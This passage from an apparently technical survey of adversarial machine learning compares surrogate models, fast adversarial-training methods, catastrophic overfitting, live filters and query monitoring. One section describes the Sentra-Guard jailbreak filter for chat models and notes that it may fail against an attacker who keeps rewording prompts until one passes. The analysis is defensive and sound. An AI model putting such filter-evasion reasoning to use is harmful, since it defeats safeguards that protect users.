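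It isn't clear how much a closely related model would help an attacker. Tramèr and colleagues found that one of their Inception v3 networks resisted adversarial examples made on another whose training used one more fixed network. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, studied more generally whether attackers should use a defended surrogate. They ran nine attacks on 181 models, with ε at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

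Attacks did best on average when the surrogate and victim were both defended or both undefended. Against undefended victims, undefended surrogates lowered accuracy by 49 points more than the best defended surrogate on CIFAR-10, and by 25 points more on ImageNet. Against defended victims, even the least effective defended surrogate beat the undefended ones, by 4.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.7 on ImageNet. These gaps look small partly because attacks on defended models do less damage overall. Tests that use only undefended surrogates, as most published ones do, can understate the damage by a factor of up to 3.73. PubDef's tests avoid this error because half of the 24 public models had some form of robust training.

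*Defense That Attacks* (2025) is subtitled "How Robust Models Become Better Attackers". The averages from Fenaux and colleagues support that claim for defended victims but not for undefended ones, at least with changes this small. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) suggests that, within a family of similar defences, a good surrogate is a model whose sensitive pixels form a compact set, because other models in the family are likely to be sensitive in the same places. A published defence may therefore help attackers against everyone who uses a similar one.

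Fenaux and colleagues conclude that a defender can gain by hiding whether a model has a defence, and that a mixture of defences helps further when the attacker doesn't know which one is in use. The mixture's benefit disappears once the attacker finds out. An attacker who doesn't know can hedge by computing one perturbation on surrogates with and without defences, as the winners of the 2017 contest did.

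## Defence by speed: cheaper training, live filters and query monitoring

Adversarial training computes an attack on every picture the model trains on, so a faster attack algorithm reduces the computation this defence needs. YOPO, which the ROOM paper combines with its own method to attack camera frames, began as a way to speed up training. Defenders also need speed after training. A filter on live data has to finish before the system needs the input, and an owner who learns of a new attack has to quickly repair a model already in use.

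### What adversarial training costs

Adversarial training looks for parameters θ that keep the loss low under the worst permitted change δ:

min_θ E[ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ], over all δ within ε

where E is the average over the training data. The defender usually approximates the worst change with PGD. For each batch, a small group of pictures processed together, ordinary training makes one forward and one backward pass to get the gradient for the parameters. A k-step PGD attack adds k more forward and backward passes, so the whole computation takes about k + 1 times as long.

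Measured training times roughly agree with the formula. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) reported that a CIFAR-10 network took 780 minutes to train ordinarily and 5,418 minutes with seven-step PGD. That is 6.9 times as long, where the formula gives 8. They also cited an ImageNet project that trained on 30-step attacks, which took 31 times the computation of ordinary training and needed 128 graphics processors.

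Training with fewer steps saves time but can badly weaken the defence. In *You Only Propagate Once*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them with a 40-step attack. Accuracy was 96.6% after training with 40 steps, 77.0% with ten and 42.4% with five.

### Getting more from each pass

A single backward pass can produce the gradients for both the parameters and the pixels. Shafahi and colleagues' "free" training uses both to update the model and the perturbation at the same time. This allows only one attack step per pass, so the method trains on the same batch m times in a row. It also divides the number of epochs by m, which keeps the total computation about the same.

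With each batch repeated eight times (m = 8), free training took 785 minutes on CIFAR-10, almost exactly as long as ordinary training. At an ε of 8/255, the resulting network was 46.3% accurate against PGD with restarts, compared with 45.5% for a PGD-trained network that took 5,418 minutes. Repeating batches lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures, from 91.5% with m at 2 to 83.9% with m at 10. On ImageNet at an ε of 4/255, free training reached 31.8% accuracy under attack, while two-step PGD training reached 36.3% but took 3.5 times as long.

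YOPO takes advantage of the fact that a perturbation enters the network through the first layer. The gradient for the pixels is therefore a product of two factors: how the loss depends on the first layer's output, which takes a full pass to compute, and how that output depends on the pixels, which is cheap. YOPO computes the first factor, p, and holds it fixed for several updates:

δ ← δ + α · p · ∇f₀(x + δ)

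where f₀ is the first layer. It then makes another full pass and repeats. One version makes 15 pixel updates with only five full passes, and it uses all five to update the parameters as well. Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with a large network:

| Training | Accuracy, unaltered pictures | Accuracy, 20-step PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.0% | 233 |
| PGD, 3 steps | 90.1% | 39.2% | 1,134 |
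| PGD, 10 steps | 87.3% | 47.0% | 2,713 |
| Free, m = 8 | 86.3% | 47.0% | 667 |
| YOPO, 3 full passes | 87.3% | 43.0% | 299 |
| YOPO, 5 full passes | 86.7% | 48.0% | 476 |

YOPO with five passes was 5.7 times as fast as ten-step PGD and at least as robust. Its one-point lead in robustness over free training is less certain, because free training also reached 48.0% when Shafahi and colleagues used the same network design and batch size with m set to 10.

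### One step from a random start

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained networks with FGSM, the attack that needs the least computation. Researchers had dismissed FGSM for training because the resulting networks failed against PGD. Wong and colleagues changed only the starting point. The attack first moves each pixel by a random amount between −ε and ε, then takes one gradient step of size α and limits each pixel's total change to the same range. Each batch needs two forward and backward passes.

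They also borrowed general techniques for fast training, such as lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls. All the CIFAR-10 networks in this table were trained with these techniques, and ε was 8/255.

| Training | Accuracy, unaltered pictures | Accuracy, 50-step PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of ε, no random start | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12.4 |
| One step of ε, random start | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12.3 |
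| One step of 1.25ε, random start | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12.2 |
| One step of 2ε, random start | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12.1 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 68.8 |

One-step training is nearly as effective as PGD training and takes much less compute. Wong and colleagues describe it as just as effective, but PGD is 4.6 points better in their table.

The one-step attack explains only a small part of the most striking speed-up. One-step training reached 45% accuracy in 6.3 minutes, while the original PGD code of Mądry and colleagues took 4,966 minutes on the same hardware. But PGD with the general techniques and the smaller network needed only 17.5 minutes to reach 45%, so the one-step attack accounts for a factor of about 2.8 and the other changes for a factor of more than 280. On ImageNet, one-step training reached 43% at an ε of 2/255 in 12 hours, compared with 52 hours for free training.

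Besides testing with attacks, the researchers used an exact method on two small digit networks to calculate the share of pictures that would be classified correctly under every permitted change. At an ε of 0.1, the share was 96.8% after one-step training and 96.7% after PGD training, so in this case the robustness was real and not an effect of misleading gradients.

### Why robustness can suddenly collapse

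The two zeros in the last table are examples of what Wong and colleagues called catastrophic overfitting. Partway through training, accuracy against PGD drops to almost zero, while the network still resists the one-step attack it trains on. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a network's parameters every few batches to track this drop. Accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch (one pass through the training data), with most of the fall occurring over 75 batches.

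Few of the measures a defender normally monitors would have warned of the collapse. Accuracy on unaltered pictures rose from 73% to 80% between a checkpoint before the collapse and one after it. Robust accuracy measured with a three-step PGD attack also rose, to 86%, so a short attack is a poor test for this failure.

The step sizes in Wong and colleagues' table may help explain the cause. Two runs that collapsed changed every pixel by the full ε. One used a step of 2ε from a random start, which moves even a pixel that starts at −ε to +ε, and the other used a step of ε with no random start. With a random start and a step of ε, half the pixels stop short of the limit, and the root mean square change is about 0.82ε.

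Researchers disagree about why this helps. Wong and colleagues think the training examples need to cover the whole permitted range. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, argue that variety is not crucial and that a smaller change works better because the gradient is still a good guide over that distance. They also found that random starts are not enough when ε is large. At ε = 16/255, one-step training reached 22.2%, compared with 30.7% for ten-step PGD training.

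Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, side with variety. They took a network that had collapsed during training at 8/255 and attacked it with single steps of different sizes. Its accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255, so it had learned to resist particular sizes of change rather than the whole range. A related sign is that some training examples computed to raise the loss lower it instead. According to *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a few of these appear before the collapse, and penalizing them can prevent it. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the collapse to a backdoor, where a network responds to a trigger pattern instead of the picture's content.

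SORA adjusts the step to the curvature of the loss. Let g be the gradient before the step, p its sign, and g′ the gradient after the step. The next step size is

α\* = α₀ / ( 1 − pᵀg′ / ‖g‖₁ )

up to a maximum of 2ε. The fraction pᵀg′ / ‖g‖₁ is 1 if the step left the gradient unchanged, and it falls as the surface bends. With the researchers' α₀ of 0.02, a fraction of 0.9 gives the maximum, 16/255, while a fraction of 0.5 gives about 10/255 and a fraction of 0 about 5/255. Training computes both gradients anyway, and SORA applies the result to the next batch, so the adjustment is almost free. Each pixel then takes a random step between zero and α\*.

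The researchers' own tests suggest that the choice of step size matters more than the added randomness. On PathMNIST, a collection of medical images, removing the random choice of step lowered accuracy against PGD only from 45.6% to 45.4%, while removing the curvature-based step size lowered it to 17.2%. These results fit Andriushchenko and Flammarion's explanation at least as well as Teymourian and colleagues' own.

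### Returning to an earlier average

The simplest remedy is to check PGD accuracy during training and stop when it falls. Wong and colleagues recovered 38.9% this way from the run without a random start. Pan instead keeps training and returns the network to an average of its earlier parameters. After each batch, the average w̄ moves slightly towards the current parameters w:

w̄ ← 0.9995 · w̄ + 0.0005 · w

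In the run Pan followed, the averaged network kept 44% to 46% accuracy against PGD while the current network collapsed. Pan then tested parameters at various points between the two networks. The training loss at these points stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, even though the collapsed network had lost 69% to 77% of its robustness. The loss therefore provides almost no signal to push the parameters back.

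The proposed fix resets w to the average w̄ whenever PGD accuracy on held-out pictures drops too far below its best value. It removed the collapse in all of Pan's runs that used it, while half the CIFAR-10 runs without it collapsed. However, these runs used a more elaborate training method that also penalizes differences between the outputs for unaltered and altered pictures. Resetting does not work with plain FGSM training, where Pan first observed the drift. According to Pan, this is because the drift there has a steady direction and eventually pulls the average along.

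### Fast training in 2026

In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) ran more than twenty methods with the same network, data and number of epochs. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results, averaged over three runs. AutoAttack is a standard combination of strong attacks.

| Method | Accuracy, unaltered pictures | Accuracy, AutoAttack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with averaged parameters | 82.4% | 50.5% | 117 |
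| PGD | 85.4% | 44.3% | 116 |
| NuAT (penalizes differences in output) | 81.0% | 50.1% | 49 |
| LIET (removes label information) | 80.7% | 50.0% | 43 |
| GradAlign (penalizes differences between nearby gradients) | 79.4% | 48.0% | 94 |
| Free | 75.2% | 44.3% | 33 |
| One step, random start | 77.7% | 43.1% | 32 |
| ELLE (penalizes curvature) | 77.8% | 32.5% | 49 |

The best fast methods come within half a point of the best PGD result in less than half the training time. Pan and Yao conclude that fast methods can match or surpass PGD training, but on CIFAR-10 they surpass it only when PGD is used without parameter averaging. Averaging improved PGD's result by 6 points and added almost no training time.

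Collapse is still a risk. ELLE's results had a standard deviation of 25 points over three runs, so at least one run probably collapsed. Pan's resetting method later reached 50.5% on CIFAR-10, matching the best PGD result, and on CIFAR-100 it beat PGD by a quarter of a point with about half the compute. Pan took the other methods' results from the benchmark, which makes the comparison fairly direct, but differences this small need independent replication.

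Success on CIFAR-10 also doesn't guarantee success on other data. On PathMNIST, Teymourian and colleagues measured 1.9% accuracy under AutoAttack for each of two earlier fast methods and 35.5% for SORA. They searched for settings that would make the earlier methods work well on both PathMNIST and the usual collections, but found none. Even the best networks in the benchmark fail on about half the pictures at 8/255. Adversarial training takes much less computation than it did in 2017, but the networks have become only moderately more robust.

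### Filters that run live

A defender can also use a filter to inspect inputs as they arrive. This delays every input, including the harmless ones, and the acceptable delay depends on the system. A camera running at 25 frames a second leaves 40 milliseconds per frame for the filter and the model together. The denoiser that won the 2017 contest took about half a second per picture on the hardware of the time. Someone typing to a chat model would hardly notice that delay.

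*Sentra-Guard* (Hasan, Mehedi and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter for prompts that try to make a chat model ignore its safety training. The filter translates each prompt into English and runs three checks in parallel. The first compares the prompt with stored examples, the second uses a classifier trained on harmful and harmless prompts, and the third uses a general language model to judge which of those two labels fits. The filter adds the three scores using fixed weights, and people review the unclear cases.

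The researchers report an average delay of 47 milliseconds, though the slowest cases matter more than the average for a system with a hard deadline. They put two rival systems at over 600 milliseconds and 6.95 seconds, but these figures come from other papers and presumably other hardware. The 47 milliseconds cannot include human review. The classifier reads at most 64 tokens (words or parts of words), so a filter that read long documents in full would probably take longer.

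The error rates are harder to believe. The paper's summary gives a detection rate of 99.96%, but a table gives 99.996%, which means 0.004% of attacks get through, or one in 25,000. The researchers describe training on about 56,000 prompts and using 70% of their data for training, 15% for tuning and 15% for testing. This suggests a test set of roughly 12,000 prompts, in which a single miss would be 0.008%. The 0.004% figure may therefore include prompts from outside the test set, or it may be a mistake.

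Hasan and colleagues assume an attacker who sees only whether the filter blocked a prompt. The main reported rates come from a fixed collection of prompts, so they don't measure what happens when such an attacker keeps rewording a prompt until it passes. A filter that scores nearly perfectly on known prompts could still fail against this attacker, as many other defences have.

False alarms also add up quickly on live data. A camera running at 25 frames a second produces 90,000 frames an hour, so a filter that wrongly rejects 0.1% of them would raise 90 false alarms an hour.

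### Watching for repeated queries

A defender can look for suspicious series of inputs instead of judging each input separately. A black-box attacker with query access typically submits thousands of slightly different versions of one picture and uses the answers to choose the next change. *Blacklight* (2020) describes a monitor that computes a short fingerprint for every incoming picture. Near-identical pictures have similar fingerprints, so the monitor can recognize a series without comparing whole pictures.

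The developers report that *Blacklight* often detected an attack after a handful of queries, when the attack would have needed several thousand to succeed. They also tested adaptive attackers, including a simulated one who learns the exact gradient from every query and so needs far fewer queries. *Blacklight* detected all such attacks that imitated Carlini and Wagner's method and 81% of those that imitated PGD. These results are strong, but a test by outside attackers would be more convincing than the developers' own.

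An attack prepared on surrogates gives such a monitor little to detect, because the attacker does all the trial and error on models they control and sends the victim only the finished picture. If one attempt succeeds 2% of the time, as was typical for targeted images made on one surrogate in 2016, the attacker needs about 50 attempts on average. At 95%, one attempt is usually enough. Query monitoring therefore becomes less useful as transfer improves. Even at 2%, an attacker who can use a different picture for each attempt may not produce a recognizable series, but one who must alter a particular picture has to submit another similar version after each failure.

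Monitoring for near-identical pictures probably has two other gaps. It would miss an attacker who trains a surrogate by querying the victim with varied pictures. Ordinary use on live video would also resemble an attack, because consecutive frames are nearly identical.

Query monitoring could still complement PubDef, which resists attacks transferred from public models but not the query attacks that *Blacklight* is meant to stop. An attacker with a good private surrogate model might get past both.

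### Repairing a model after release

A defender cannot train against an attack that nobody has invented yet. Dai and Xiang (2024), in *Position*, argue that most research studies a single type of attack, usually one with a fixed limit on how much the input can change, and that a defence should also be able to adapt quickly to new types. They call this ability adversarial resilience. In one version of the problem, continual adaptive robustness, the defender learns about new kinds of perturbation over time and updates the model after each one.

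They connect it with two older aims, resisting several known attacks at once and resisting attacks that the defender has not foreseen. The better a model resists unforeseen attacks, the less damage it suffers before an update arrives. The update then has to produce a model that resists both old and new attacks.

*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) gives the example of a company that releases a model trained to resist small changes to pixel values. Researchers later publish an attack that shifts parts of the picture instead. The company must then add protection against the new attack without losing the old protection, and attackers can exploit the weakness until it does.

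An attacker with a working method can use it quickly. Attacks on the encoders of vision-language models took 6 to 10 seconds per picture, whereas Wong and colleagues' fast method took 12 hours to train an ImageNet classifier. In that time, an attacker could attack about 4,300 pictures at 10 seconds each. This comparison is rough because the models and hardware differ. Inventing a new type of attack can take researchers far longer than retraining a model, but they only have to do it once.

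Retraining is also only one part of a repair. The owner has to notice the attack first, and after retraining has to test the new model against old attacks and deliver it to every device that uses it. The fast-training studies measured only the training, on research networks much smaller than a commercial vision-language model, so their times don't show how long a deployed system would stay exposed.

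Some defences can be updated more quickly. When reviewers confirm a prompt is harmful, Sentra-Guard adds it to its stored examples without retraining. Hasan and colleagues say this cuts the time to adapt by more than 90%, but it should help mainly against prompts that resemble the stored one. Even full retraining can leave a model vulnerable to a similar attack, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found with universal perturbations.
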